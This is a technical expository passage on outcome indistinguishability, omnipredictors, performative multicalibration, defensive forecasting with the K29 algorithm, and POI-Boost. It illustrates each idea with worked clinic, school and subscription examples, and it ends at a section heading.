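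With many tests, an update that fixes one problem may create another, so it isn't obvious that the algorithm ever stops. The proof that it does tracks the average squared distance between the predictions and the true probabilities, E[(p*(x) − p(x))²]. Expanding the square shows that an update reduces this distance by at least

Δ · E[(p*(x) − p(x)) · c(x, p(x))] − (Δ²/4) · E[c(x, p(x))²].

By the earlier calculation, the first expectation equals Δ. The second is at most 1, because c is −1, 0 or 1. Each update therefore reduces the squared distance by at least ¾Δ², which is more than ¾ε². Moving predictions back into the range from 0 to 1 can only bring them closer to the truth. A predictor that gives everyone 50% starts with a squared distance of at most ¼, and the distance can't go below zero, so the algorithm makes at most 1/(3ε²) updates. For ε = 0.05, the limit is 133 updates.

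The algorithm doesn't use the true probabilities, which appear only in the proof. The bound doesn't depend on how complicated these probabilities are or on how many tests the class contains, although more tests make each audit harder.

The finished predictor may still be far from the truth. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their result can be read as a way to learn an incorrect model whose errors no efficient inspection would reveal. Which errors the tests can detect also depends on the available features. If a hospital later adds a new measurement, tests that use it may detect errors the old tests missed. The hospital can then resume updating from its existing predictor, and the squared-distance argument still limits the total number of updates.

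### One predictor for many losses

A predictor that passes the right tests can also replace many separately trained models. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021) observe in *Omnipredictors* that one medical prediction often serves several decisions. Wrongly clearing someone with an infectious disease does more harm if they work in a nursing home than if they want to go for a walk. With ordinary loss minimization, each loss function needs its own model, and a model can't be trained in advance for a treatment that doesn't exist yet.

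If we knew the true probability p*(x), we wouldn't need to retrain. For any loss ℓ(d, y), let k(p) be the decision with the lowest expected loss when the outcome is 1 with probability p. For squared error, k(p) = p. For the absolute error |y − d|, k(p) is 1 if p is at least one half, and 0 otherwise. A predictor p is an omnipredictor for a class of losses and a class H of rival rules if, for every loss ℓ in the first class and every rule h in H,

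E[ℓ(k(p(x)), y)] ≤ E[ℓ(h(x), y)] + ε.

Someone who treats the predictions as true probabilities makes decisions about as good as those of the best rival, even if that rival was chosen specifically for the loss in question.

A model trained for one loss usually can't do this. In an example from the same paper, a person has two positive features, x₁ and x₂, and the outcome is 1 with probability x₁/(x₁ + x₂). The best straight line for separating likely from unlikely cases has a different slope for each relative weighting of false positives and false negatives. A classifier trained for one weighting learns only one slope, and moving its cutoff doesn't recover the others.

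One predictor can serve two losses. Suppose a clinic predicts the probability p that each of 1,000 patients already has a heart condition, so its decisions can't change the outcome. It uses p to decide who gets a blood test and who gets an invasive examination. For the blood test, the loss is 9 for missing a case and 1 for testing a healthy patient. For the examination, the loss is 1 for either mistake. If the loss is m for a missed case and a for an unnecessary procedure, the clinic should act when p·m > (1 − p)·a, or equivalently when p > a/(a + m). The cutoff is therefore 10% for the blood test and 50% for the examination.

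| Predicted chance | Patients | Patients with the condition | Blood test? | Examination? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 20 | No | No |
| 20% | 400 | 80 | Yes | No |
| 70% | 200 | 140 | Yes | Yes |

The blood-test rule tests 380 healthy patients and misses 20 cases, for a total loss of 380 + 9 × 20 = 560. The examination rule examines 60 healthy patients and misses 100 cases, for a total loss of 60 + 100 = 160. A rival rule that acts on all 500 patients over 60, of whom 160 have the condition, would act on 340 healthy patients and miss 80 cases. Its loss would be 340 + 9 × 80 = 1,060 for the blood test and 340 + 80 = 420 for the examination.

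### Why passing the tests is enough

The original proof that omnipredictors can be learned relied on multicalibration. Multicalibration implies that, among the people who receive the prediction v, a rival's decisions are uncorrelated with the outcomes. If the loss is convex in the decision, replacing the rival's decisions with their average can't raise the expected loss. So the rival does no better on these people than some single decision, and k(v) is the best single decision because a fraction v of them have outcome 1. The 2021 paper by Gopalan and colleagues gives examples of nonconvex losses for which multicalibration isn't enough.

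Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, found a more direct proof that works for other losses too. It uses the losses themselves as tests, so a test may now output any number, and the predictor passes if the average output is about the same on real and modelled records. There are two requirements:

- Hypothesis OI: for each loss, every rival rule h has about the same expected loss on real outcomes as on modelled ones.
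- Decision OI: for each loss, so does the rule k(p(x)) read off from the predictor.

If both hold with error ε, then

real loss of k(p(x)) ≤ modelled loss of k(p(x)) + ε
≤ modelled loss of h + ε
≤ real loss of h + 2ε.

The first and last steps are the two requirements. The middle step holds exactly, however inaccurate the predictor is, because modelled outcomes come from the predictor. In the modelled world, p(x) is the true probability, so k(p(x)) is the best decision. Passing the tests ensures that this decision is also nearly best in the real world.

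Loss OI combines the two conditions, requiring only that the difference between the two rules' losses, ℓ(h(x), y) − ℓ(k(p(x)), y), have about the same average on real and modelled outcomes. Hypothesis OI and decision OI together imply loss OI, which also implies omniprediction.

The earlier calculation applies to both requirements, with the weight c now equal to ℓ(d, 1) − ℓ(d, 0), the difference the outcome makes to the loss of decision d. For the blood test, c is −1 for patients the clinic tests and 9 for patients it doesn't. Hypothesis OI is then multiaccuracy with weights that depend on the rival's decisions, and decision OI is calibration with weights that depend on the prediction. A predictor that meets both kinds of condition has calibrated multiaccuracy. When the rivals are yes-or-no rules, a predictor meets both requirements for any loss if it is calibrated and gets the number of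 cases right among the people each rule acts on.

This requirement is weaker than multicalibration. Suppose that in the clinic, 60 of the 250 older patients with a 20% prediction have the condition, instead of the expected 50, and 95 of the 150 older patients with a 70% prediction have it, instead of the expected 105. The errors cancel among older patients, so the comparison with the age rule is unaffected. But decisions based on the predictor may then be worse than those of a rule outside H. Suppose a third procedure has a loss of 17 for a missed case and 3 for an unnecessary procedure. The cutoff is then 15%, so the clinic would treat all 400 patients with a 20% prediction. Only 20 of the 150 younger patients in this group have the condition. Treating these 150 gives a total loss of 390, while leaving them untreated would give 340. A predictor multicalibrated for the two age groups would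 have given these younger patients a lower prediction.

When the rivals' decisions can take many values, the weights in hypothesis OI can be more complex functions than the rivals themselves. A predictor can therefore be perfectly multicalibrated for a class of rivals, which makes it an omnipredictor for convex losses, and still fail loss OI. Gopalan, Hu and colleagues give an example in which the loss is the fourth power of the error. In their preliminary experiments, a predictor with calibrated multiaccuracy matched, and sometimes beat, the best linear model trained for each of several common losses.

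Decision OI also doesn't require full calibration. Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, proved that for bounded losses it is enough for the predicted number of cases to be about right both above and below every cutoff. This makes sense because the clinic's decisions depend only on which side of a cutoff a patient falls. With this weaker condition, learning an omnipredictor takes hardly more data than minimizing a single loss.

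### Omnipredictors can be wrong on average

All these proofs show that accurate predictions lead to good decisions. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) showed in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* that the reverse doesn't hold, because an omnipredictor can get even the overall frequency of the event wrong.

A small version of their example uses two fair coins. The event happens if exactly one coin lands heads, and each rival rule may look at only one coin. Seeing one coin doesn't change the odds of the event, so no rival can do better than the best fixed decision for a 50% chance. A predictor that always gives 50% leads to that decision, so it is an omnipredictor. A second predictor gives 100% when exactly one coin lands heads and 50% otherwise. It is right whenever it gives 100%, and otherwise it leads to the same decision as the first predictor. Its decisions are at least as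 good under every loss, so it is also an omnipredictor. But its predictions average 75% even though the event happens half the time, and the event never happens when it gives 50%.

The general proof uses the fact that moving any of an omnipredictor's predictions towards the truth can't increase any of the losses. The losses still can't increase if one corrects only the predictions that are too low, though this can make the average prediction less accurate. Casacuberta and colleagues show that, for convex losses with bounded slopes, if some yes-or-no outcome is nearly uncorrelated with every rival's decisions, there is an omnipredictor whose average prediction is off by at least 25 points.

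Loss OI is stricter. In the coin example, a rival that always outputs 0 has a real squared error of 0.5 but a modelled one of 0.75, so the second predictor fails loss OI. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that loss OI is equivalent to calibrated multiaccuracy, up to a constant factor in the error, under two mild conditions: the rivals include every fixed decision, and the loss function has a neutral decision, which gives the same loss whatever the outcome, as 50% does under squared error.

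The proof uses the neutral decision as the rival to k(p(x)). The neutral decision's loss is the same on real and modelled outcomes, so if the difference between the two rules' losses matches, the loss of k(p(x)) must match too, which gives decision OI. The loss of every other rival must then also match, which gives hypothesis OI with at most twice the error. The condition excludes losses such as ℓ = y, which no decision can affect in this setting.

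Omniprediction guarantees good decisions to someone who uses the read-off rule with a loss in the class and compares the result with the given rivals. It guarantees nothing to someone who uses the predictions in another way, such as a hospital manager who adds them up to decide how many beds to buy, and it is therefore not a standard of truthfulness. In the coin example, that manager would buy 50% more beds than the hospital needs. Loss OI protects the manager because it requires the totals to be right, both overall and when weighted as the rivals define, although the predictions for individual patients can still be wrong.

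Most known methods for learning omnipredictors achieve calibrated multiaccuracy or multicalibration, so their predictors are also accurate on average. Casacuberta and colleagues suggest that these methods may be sacrificing efficiency, because more predictors qualify as omnipredictors than satisfy loss OI. A more efficient method that aimed only for omniprediction could lose this accuracy, so anyone who needs accurate probabilities should test for that separately.

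## The case for forecasts that pass tests on the outcomes they cause

The tests in the previous section compare a model with outcomes that would have happened anyway. Perdomo applies the same kind of test to outcomes that the forecasts cause. A forecaster who announced a self-confirming forecast to every person would pass all such tests, but self-confirming forecasts may not exist or may be hard to find. Perdomo proves that a forecaster who can randomize can always come close to passing, however people respond to forecasts, and doesn't need to know their response. The proof covers large classes of tests, as long as each test's result varies continuously with the forecast.

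The announced forecast p is now itself the decision that people respond to. A forecaster looks at a person's features x and announces p, possibly drawing it at random, and the outcome y is then 1 with probability p*(x, p). As before, a test amounts to a weight c(x, p) on the forecaster's errors. The forecaster is performatively multicalibrated for a class C of weights, with error ε, if

|E[c(x, p) · (y − p)]| ≤ ε for every c in C.

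The only change from ordinary outcome indistinguishability is that the outcome y depends on the forecast p. If C contains only the constant weight 1, the average forecast must match the overall frequency, which is what Simon (1954) and Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) asked for. If C contained every bounded weight, each forecast would have to be self-confirming for the person who hears it.

### Treating people as an adversary

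The forecaster doesn't know p*(x, p) and sees only one outcome for each forecast announced. Perdomo handles this by solving a seemingly harder problem, a game played in rounds. In each round, the forecaster commits to a rule that turns features into a forecast. An adversary who knows the rule then picks the next person and that person's outcome. The forecaster must keep the total weighted error, Σ c(xₜ, pₜ)(yₜ − pₜ), growing more slowly than the number of rounds for every c in C. People reacting to a forecast have fewer options than this adversary, so a method that works in the game also works on them.

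A forecaster can pass these tests even if an adversary always chooses the outcome further from the forecast, because the tests add up errors over many rounds and errors in opposite directions cancel. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) starts with the case where the only weight is the constant 1. Someone who knows nothing about basketball can forecast a player's free throws by announcing 0 for the first throw and then always repeating the result of the previous throw. The forecasts are the outcomes delayed by one round, so the two totals never differ by more than one, and the forecaster passes the test almost perfectly.

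More demanding tests need a better method, but it still works by correcting past errors. The method dates from 2005, when *Defensive Forecasting*, by Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, described an imaginary sceptic who bets against the forecaster at the odds the forecasts imply. The paper showed that if the size and direction of the sceptic's bet vary continuously with the forecast, the forecaster can always choose a forecast at which the sceptic can't gain, whatever the outcome.

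### The K29 algorithm

Perdomo uses K29, an algorithm from the same work. Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues derived it in *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* from a version of the law of large numbers that Andrei Kolmogorov proved in 1929, which is where the name comes from.

K29 needs a kernel, a function that measures how similarly the tests treat two cases. For a finite class C, the kernel can be

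k((x, p), (x′, p′)) = the sum over all c in C of c(x, p) · c(x′, p′).

In round t, with a new person xₜ, the algorithm combines all its past errors into one function of the forecast p it might announce:

Sₜ(p) = the sum over earlier rounds i of k((xₜ, p), (xᵢ, pᵢ)) · (yᵢ − pᵢ).

Roughly, Sₜ(p) is positive if past forecasts in cases like this one were too low, and negative if they were too high. The algorithm then follows three steps:

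1. If Sₜ(1) is zero or more, forecast 1.
2. Otherwise, if Sₜ(0) is zero or less, forecast 0.
3. Otherwise, Sₜ is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so it must cross zero in between. Find the crossing by binary search and forecast that value.

Take the school that tutors every student whose forecast is below 50%, where tutored students always graduate and the others never do. If the students have identical records, only the forecasts matter. We can then use two weights, p and 1 − p, which emphasize errors in high and low forecasts respectively. The kernel for two forecasts p and p′ is pp′ + (1 − p)(1 − p′).

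| Round | Sₜ(p) | Forecast | Graduates? | Error, y − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | No | −1 |
| 2 | −p | 0% | Yes | +1 |
| 3 | 1 − 2p | 50% | No | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 − 2p | 37.5% | Yes | +0.625 |

In round 1 there are no past errors, so Sₜ is zero everywhere and step 1 gives a forecast of 100%. The student gets no tutor and doesn't graduate. In round 2, this error makes Sₜ(p) equal to −p, which is negative at 1 and zero at 0, so step 2 gives a forecast of 0%. That student gets a tutor and graduates, which adds 1 − p to the sum. In round 3, Sₜ(p) is 1 − 2p, which is positive at 0, negative at 1, and crosses zero at 50%.

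The fourth round needs a longer search. The midpoint, 0.5, gives −0.25, so the crossing is lower. The next try, 0.25, gives +0.25, so the crossing is higher than that, and 0.375 gives zero. The next four forecasts are about 53%, 41%, 54% and 42%, and over time the forecasts approach 50% from both sides.

To see why the algorithm works, let A and B be the running totals of the errors weighted by p and by 1 − p. A new error e at forecast p adds pe to A and (1 − p)e to B, so A² + B² changes by

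2e · Sₜ(p) + e² · k(p, p).

The three steps ensure that the first term is never positive. After a forecast of 1, the error can't be positive and Sₜ(1) isn't negative. After a forecast of 0, the signs reverse. At a crossing, Sₜ is zero. The second term is at most 1 here, so after T rounds A² + B² is at most T, and neither total exceeds √T. For a class of |C| weights between −1 and 1, the same argument gives a limit of √(T|C|). The average weighted error therefore shrinks towards zero, even though the school's tutoring makes every forecast wrong by at least 50 points.

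With other kernels, K29 can handle infinitely many tests at once, including all linear functions of the features up to a given size. It also behaves sensibly when no adversary chooses the outcomes. Vovk and colleagues ran it on 1,000 simulated fair coin flips, then 1,000 zeros, then 1,000 ones. On the coin flips, its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from the running frequency of ones. The forecasts fell fairly quickly when the zeros began and rose when the ones began, pausing around 50%.

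### From the game to a published forecaster

After playing the game against real people for n rounds, the developer has n forecasting rules, one from each round. For every new person, the published forecaster picks one of these rules at random and announces that rule's forecast. Computer scientists call this step online-to-batch conversion. The developer can't publish just the last rule, because the guarantee covers the total error over all rounds and any single rule may be badly wrong.

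Perdomo proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the published forecaster satisfies

|E[c(x, p) · (y − p)]| ≤ Regret(n)/n + 4√((log|C| + log(1/δ))/n)

for every c in C, when the weights lie between −1 and 1. Regret(n) is the largest total weighted error that the online algorithm can leave after n rounds, which for K29 is √(n|C|). The square-root term allows for luck in the outcomes the developer happened to see. This luck averages out for the same reason as in the mixtures that Farina and Perdomo build from no-regret learners. The log|C| is the price of having every test hold at once.

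For 100 tests and δ = 1%, the bound is 0.22 after 10,000 rounds, which is too loose to be useful, and 0.022 after a million. No method can improve on the 1/√n rate in general, since even the error in estimating how often a biased coin lands heads shrinks no faster than that.

This argument doesn't require the response to be continuous. The 1954 proofs needed continuity because they concerned a single self-confirming forecast, but a random mixture can put some forecasts on each side of a jump so that their errors cancel. The published forecaster relies on people responding as they did during training, while the online version allows the adversary to change its behaviour in every round.

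### Why these forecasters are stable

Passing the right tests also makes a forecaster performatively stable under squared error. For any rival rule h and any outcome y,

(y − h(x))² − (y − p)² = (p − h(x))² + 2(p − h(x))(y − p).

The first term on the right is never negative. The last term averages to twice the difference between two weighted errors, with weights p and h(x). If C includes both weights, each weighted error averages at most ε in absolute value, so no rival's average squared error can be more than 4ε below the forecaster's on the data the forecaster produced. Perdomo's theorem uses the weights p − ½ and h(x) − ½ and half the squared error, which gives a margin of 2ε.

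The tests at the school are enough for this. Their weights add up to 1, so the tests also limit the average error with any constant weight. This covers every rival that gives all students the same forecast.

The calculation compares p and h(x) on the same outcomes, so it doesn't establish optimality. Perdomo therefore describes stability as the natural result of using online calibration algorithms on people who respond to forecasts.

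### Tests that jump at a cutoff

K29 needs tests that vary continuously with the forecast, because otherwise Sₜ could jump from positive to negative without ever equaling zero. This rules out ordinary calibration checks, which pick out the people who received one exact forecast or a forecast in a certain range.

In the school example, the event happens exactly when the forecast is below one half. A. P. Dawid used the same rule to prove that no deterministic method is calibrated on every sequence of outcomes. Vovk and colleagues observe that their algorithm's forecasts drift towards 50% when outcomes follow this rule. The event then always follows forecasts just below 50% and never follows those at or just above it, but continuous tests can't separate the two groups, and neither can an observer who reads the forecasts to limited precision.

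An auditor at the school could easily tell them apart by comparing students above and below the tutoring cutoff. Every student below it graduates, so forecasts there are too low by more than 50 points, and every forecast at or above it is too high by at least 50 points. At least half of the students must fall on one side, so the error on that side, weighted by its share of students, is at least 25 points however the forecaster randomizes its forecasts. Performative multicalibration is always achievable only because its class of tests excludes comparisons like this one, which is an obvious check for a school that assigns tutors by the same cutoff.

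Perdomo and Recht describe a remedy for ordinary forecasting that rounds each forecast at random to one of the nearest values on a grid. A forecast of 89%, for example, becomes 90% most of the time and 85% otherwise. If the outcome can't depend on which way the rounding goes, the errors at each announced value average out, and the forecaster passes the ordinary check. This doesn't help at the school, because the rounded forecast determines whether a student gets a tutor.

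### Passing the tests with nearly the highest possible error

Perdomo also shows that a forecaster can pass every continuous test and still be almost useless. The example is the curve from the first section whose true probability is always one percentage point away from the announcement:

g(p) = p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and g(p) = p − 0.01 if p is above 0.5.

No single forecast matches the frequency it causes, but suppose the forecaster announces 50% half the time and 50.1% the other half. The event happens 51% of the time after the first announcement and 49.1% after the second. The average announcement and the overall frequency are both 50.05%.

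For a general weight c, and a higher announcement of 0.5 + α in place of 50.1%, the average weighted error is

½ · 0.01 · c(0.5) − ½ · 0.01 · c(0.5 + α) = 0.005 · [c(0.5) − c(0.5 + α)].

If c is continuous, its two values approach each other as α shrinks, and the error goes to zero. The forecaster has to choose α after seeing the tests, because for any fixed α, a steep enough continuous weight could still take clearly different values at the two announcements. If every weight changes at most ten times as fast as the forecast, α = 0.001 keeps every weighted error below 0.0001.

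A test with a discontinuous weight, 1 for forecasts up to 0.5 and 0 for higher ones, gives an error of 0.005 however small α is. No other mixture would do better against both this test and its mirror image, since at least half of the announcements must fall on one side of 0.5. An auditor might not mind an error of half a percentage point here, where the jump is small, but the corresponding error at the school was 25 points.

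The forecaster's expected squared error is about 0.25, the same as for always forecasting 50% on a fair coin, and its forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes. Always announcing 0 would make the event happen only 1% of the time, for an expected squared error of 0.01, and always announcing 1 would do equally well. Perdomo describes the mixture as having the highest performative risk of all, and it is within 0.0001 of the maximum, 0.2501, which a forecaster reaches by always announcing 0.49 or always announcing 0.51.

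The tests can exclude the accurate forecasts. Someone who always announces 0 is off by one percentage point, and fails even the constant test if ε is below 0.01. An auditor who sets ε at 0.005 would therefore reject this forecaster, whose squared error is 0.01, and accept one whose squared error is 0.25. If ε is 0.01 or more, both pass, and the tests don't distinguish between them.

An observer who saw only the mixture's record would have little reason to suspect that the forecasts influenced the outcomes, because the outcomes look like independent draws from the announced probabilities. Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster must steer outcomes as well as match them. If forecasters are judged by squared error, that means announcing 0 or 1, whether or not the resulting outcomes benefit anyone.

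### Outcomes with more than two values

All of these results concern yes-or-no outcomes or a single average. *Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) extends the online method to outcomes that are categories, numbers or lists of numbers. The forecaster announces a whole distribution instead of a probability, and the tests can examine more than its average. In one example, a forecaster predicts each day's rainfall in all 50 US states. The tests check that the average is right for each state and that pairs of states are wet together as often as the forecasts imply, with errors weighted by any linear function of the weather data. In another, the forecasts describe students' test scores, and both the average and the spread must be right within every group that a small decision tree can define. As with K29, the average error after T rounds is proportional to 1/√T.

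Binary search no longer works when a forecast consists of many numbers. In 2005, Vovk and colleagues used a fixed-point theorem to prove that each round still has a forecast that meets K29's condition on the accumulated errors, whatever the outcome. But finding that forecast is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. Farina and Perdomo instead look for a distribution over forecasts that meets the condition on average, and a recent algorithm can find one quickly.

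Because the condition averages over the random draw of the forecast while holding the outcome fixed, this shortcut allows for people who react to the distribution the forecaster draws from, but not for people who react to the particular forecast they hear. K29 avoids this problem during training because it announces one definite forecast in each round. The new method therefore doesn't by itself extend Perdomo's guarantee to test scores that depend on what a student was told.

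### Calibrated probabilities and useful prediction sets

Some users want a short list of likely outcomes instead of a probability. Conformal prediction produces a set of outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, using past cases to decide how large the set must be. For a yes-or-no outcome, the possible sets are {0}, {1} and {0, 1}, the last of which always contains the true outcome but gives no information about which one it is.

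Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, ask when prediction sets can be valid on the data that a performatively stable forecaster produces. The answer depends on a sensitivity L, an upper bound on how much the probability of any event can change when the forecaster changes by one unit. They prove that if L is 1 or more, no method using finite data can guarantee sets that are both valid and informative in every case.

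The proof compares two populations. In one, the true probability is always η above the announced one, up to a ceiling of 1 − η. In the other, it is always η below, down to a floor of η. If η is 0.0001, a forecaster that keeps correcting itself ends up announcing 99.99% in the first population and 0.01% in the second. The only informative set with 90% coverage is {1} in the first and {0} in the second. But whatever the forecaster announces, the true probabilities in the two populations differ by at most 0.02 percentage points, so a thousand outcomes aren't enough to tell them apart reliably.

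Perdomo's result still holds in both populations, where it is easy to achieve. Someone who always announces 50% is off by only 0.01 percentage points and passes every test with bounded weights at that tolerance. But the only set with 90% coverage that a forecast of 50% supports is {0, 1}, however well calibrated the forecast is. The forecaster in the previous example also announces about 50% and could publish only {0, 1}, while someone who always announced 0 could publish {0} and be right 99% of the time.

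The impossibility result depends on requiring coverage at the exact stable forecast. Always announcing 50% is almost stable in these populations, since refitting would reduce the squared error by only η². A developer who kept this forecast would know that the outcome was close to a coin flip and would have no reason to use the sets {0} or {1}. The result is also a worst case over all populations with a given L, so it doesn't show that sets must fail in any particular application where L exceeds 1.

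When L is below 1, informative sets are possible but need about 1/(1 − L)² times as much data as they would without feedback, which is four times as much for L = 0.5 and a hundred times as much for L = 0.9. Mahrous and Di Pietro illustrate L with a bank that lends to applicants whose credit score, between 0 and 1, is above a cutoff. In this example, L is the effect of a loan on the chance of repayment multiplied by the highest density of applicants' scores. If a loan changes that chance by 20 percentage points and the highest density is 3, then L is 0.6 and the bank needs about six times as much data.

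In another test, partly simulated but based on real credit records, applicants altered their features in response to the model. As this manipulation grew stronger, the coverage of prediction intervals based on records from before deployment fell well below the 90% target. Retraining the model and then setting the size of the intervals on fresh data kept coverage close to 90%, but made the intervals much wider.

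## The case for modelling how outcomes respond to each decision: performative omniprediction

A forecaster can match the outcomes it causes without learning what a different forecast would have caused. The bank's depositors would want to know whether another announcement would have saved the bank, and they can't learn that from a record of well-matched forecasts. Kim and Perdomo therefore have the learner model the response function p*(x, d), which is the chance of outcome 1 for a person with features x under decision d. The learner's model p(x, d) estimates this chance for every decision that somebody might later choose.

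For the tutored students, a correct model gives a 30% chance of graduating without a tutor and a 70% chance with one. Suppose a district counts a loss of 1 for each student who doesn't graduate and a loss of c for each tutor. The expected loss per student is 0.7 without a tutor and 0.3 + c with one, so the district should hire tutors if c is below 0.4. If the price of tutoring changes, the district can repeat this comparison without retraining the model.

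In general, the rule that the model recommends for a loss ℓ is f_ℓ, where f_ℓ(x) is the decision d with the lowest value of

ℓ(x, d, 0) + p(x, d) · [ℓ(x, d, 1) − ℓ(x, d, 0)].

Comparing the decisions once is enough, because p(x, d) is already the probability of the outcome after decision d. The chosen decision's effect on the outcome therefore doesn't call for another decision.

If p equals the true response function p*, then f_ℓ is the best possible rule for every loss and in every population, because it picks the best decision for each person separately. But p* may be too complicated to learn or even to write down, so Kim and Perdomo set a weaker requirement. For a class L of losses and a class H of comparison rules, p is a performative omnipredictor with error ε if, for every ℓ in L, the performative risk of f_ℓ is at most ε above that of the best rule in H.

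Performative omniprediction is more ambitious than ordinary omniprediction. A clinic's losses for a blood test and an invasive examination weigh mistakes differently, but knowing who is ill helps minimize both. When decisions change outcomes, one loss can favour an outcome that another penalizes, and the same model has to work for both.

### Two conditions and a three-step proof

The real loss of a rule h is its expected loss when outcomes follow p*(x, h(x)), which is its performative risk. The modelled loss is its expected loss when outcomes follow p(x, h(x)) instead. Kim and Perdomo require the two to agree for two kinds of rule:

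- Performative OI: for every loss in L and every rival rule in H, the real and modelled losses differ by at most ε.
- Performative decision OI: for every loss ℓ in L, the real and modelled losses of the recommended rule f_ℓ differ by at most ε.

These conditions adapt hypothesis OI and decision OI to settings where the outcomes depend on which rule is used. The model has to match a different set of outcomes for each rule, whereas in ordinary prediction the outcomes are the same for every rule.

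If both conditions hold, then for every ℓ in L and h in H,

real loss of f_ℓ ≤ modelled loss of f_ℓ + ε
≤ modelled loss of h + ε
≤ real loss of h + 2ε.

As in the proof for ordinary omnipredictors, the first and last steps follow from the two conditions. The middle step holds because f_ℓ gives each person the decision with the lowest modelled loss. The model is therefore a performative omnipredictor with error 2ε.

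Kim and Perdomo point out that the proof uses only one direction of each condition. The model must not underestimate the loss from the rules it recommends, or overestimate the loss from the alternatives, by too much. The opposite errors don't make the decisions worse.

To see why the second condition is needed, suppose the school can also make students repeat a year. All the students have identical records, and repeating a year would lower their chance of graduating to 20%, but the model predicts 90%. The model satisfies performative OI because its predictions are accurate under both rival rules, tutoring everyone and tutoring no one. Under the loss 1 − y, the decision with the lowest modelled loss is to make everyone repeat the year. The model predicts that 10% will then fail to graduate, but 80% do. This gap violates performative decision OI. Such errors are likely in practice because choosing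 the decision with the lowest modelled loss favours decisions whose loss the model underestimates.

### A response that ordinary regression misses

Kim and Perdomo use a small example to show why fitting a standard model to p* can fail. A person's feature x is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the decision d is +1 or −1, and

p*(x, d) = ½ + βxd.

Let β be 0.3, so the event has an 80% chance if d matches x and 20% if it doesn't. For instance, x might record whether a subscriber prefers post or email, d which of the two a publisher uses for a reminder, and y whether the subscriber renews. L contains two opposed losses, 1 − y for the publisher and y for a charity that wants people to drop subscriptions they don't use. The rival rules are h₊(x) = x, which is best for the publisher, and h₋(x) = −x, which is best for the charity.

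A loss that measured only accuracy would be the same for all these rules. If we read d = +1 as a forecast that the event will happen and d = −1 as a forecast that it won't, either forecast is right 80% of the time for people with x = +1 and 20% of the time for people with x = −1. Every rule is then wrong half the time overall, even though their renewal rates range from 20% to 80%.

To learn p, the publisher could choose reminders at random, record who renews, and fit a logistic regression:

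p(x, d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ax + bd + c))).

This model adds separate contributions from x and d. But 50% of the people with x = +1 renew, because half of them received the matching reminder and half didn't. The same is true of the people with x = −1, and of the people who received each reminder. The best fit is therefore a = b = c = 0. We can check this using the slopes of the convex loss that the fit minimizes. At zero, these slopes are the averages of ½ − y, (½ − y)x and (½ − y)d. All three are zero because y averages ½ + 0.3xd for given x and d, and x and d are independent and average zero.

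The fitted model predicts 50% for everyone under either decision, so it gives neither the publisher nor the charity a reason to prefer one reminder over the other. More data wouldn't change this. The model is calibrated on the trial data and right on average for each value of x and for each value of d. It still fails performative OI, because under h₊ the publisher's modelled loss is 0.5 and the real loss is 0.2.

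An analyst who added the product xd to the regression would recover p* exactly, with a coefficient of ln 4, or about 1.39. But they would have to know that this product matters, and 30 features can form over a billion different products.

The same cancellation can hide that decisions affect outcomes at all. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a test for outcome performativity that needs no trained model. The test randomly assigns each person one of two predictions and compares the two groups' outcomes with a standard significance test. For the tutored students, whose chances differ by 40 points, about a dozen in each group can be enough. When the two probabilities are nearly equal, even 10,000 people per group may be too few, and Gower-Winter and Krempl call such cases regions of indistinguishability. The test assumes that predictions affect everyone in the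 same way. In the subscription example, both groups renew at 50%, so no sample size would help, although the choice of reminder changes every subscriber's chance of renewing by 60 points. Finding such an effect requires comparing people with the same features.

### POI-Boost

Kim and Perdomo's algorithm, POI-Boost, learns p by looking for rules whose losses the model gets wrong. Every probability p(x, d) starts at ½, and the algorithm repeats two steps:

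1. Look for a rule and a loss for which the modelled and real losses differ by at least ε. The candidates are each rival in H with each loss in L, and each recommended rule f_ℓ with its own loss ℓ. If there is no such pair, stop.
2. Let err be the modelled loss minus the real loss. For each person, take the decision d that the rule gives them, and change p(x, d) to p(x, d) − η · [ℓ(x, d, 1) − ℓ(x, d, 0)]. Replace any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1.

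The step size is η = ε · sign(err)/ℓ_max², where ℓ_max is the largest possible loss. (The paper prints it as −ε · sign(err)/ℓ_max, which would move the model away from the truth. The proof needs the version given here.)

In the subscription example, take ε = 0.1 and start with the publisher's loss, 1 − y. Here ℓ_max is 1, so each update changes a probability by 0.1.

| Round | Rule | Modelled loss | Real loss | Update |
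|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h₊ | 0.5 | 0.2 | Matching reminder: 50% → 60% |
| 2 | h₊ | 0.4 | 0.2 | Matching reminder: 60% → 70% |
| 3 | h₊ | 0.3 | 0.2 | Matching reminder: 70% → 80% |
| 4 | h₋ | 0.5 | 0.8 | Other reminder: 50% → 40% |
| 5 | h₋ | 0.6 | 0.8 | Other reminder: 40% → 30% |
| 6 | h₋ | 0.7 | 0.8 | Other reminder: 30% → 20% |

After six updates the model equals p*. It recommends h₊ to the publisher and h₋ to the charity, and it predicts the loss correctly for both, so the algorithm stops.

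The recommendations were already right after the first update. The model predicted 60% for the matching reminder and 50% for the other one, so the publisher would choose the matching reminder and the charity would choose the other. The algorithm continued because its tests also check the size of each loss. A publisher who relied on the model after round 1 would have chosen the right reminders but expected 60% of subscribers to renew instead of 80%.

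As with ordinary outcome indistinguishability, the proof that POI-Boost stops tracks the average squared distance between the model and the truth, here added up over all the decisions. Each update reduces this distance by at least

2η · err − η²ℓ_max² ≥ ε²/ℓ_max².

With m decisions the distance can't exceed m, so Kim and Perdomo conclude that there are at most mℓ_max²/ε² rounds, or 200 in the example. The limit could be four times lower, because every probability starts at ½, so no squared difference starts above ¼. In the example the distance starts at 0.18, and the first three updates reduce it by 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01. The last three reduce it by the same amounts.

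### What the model may still get wrong

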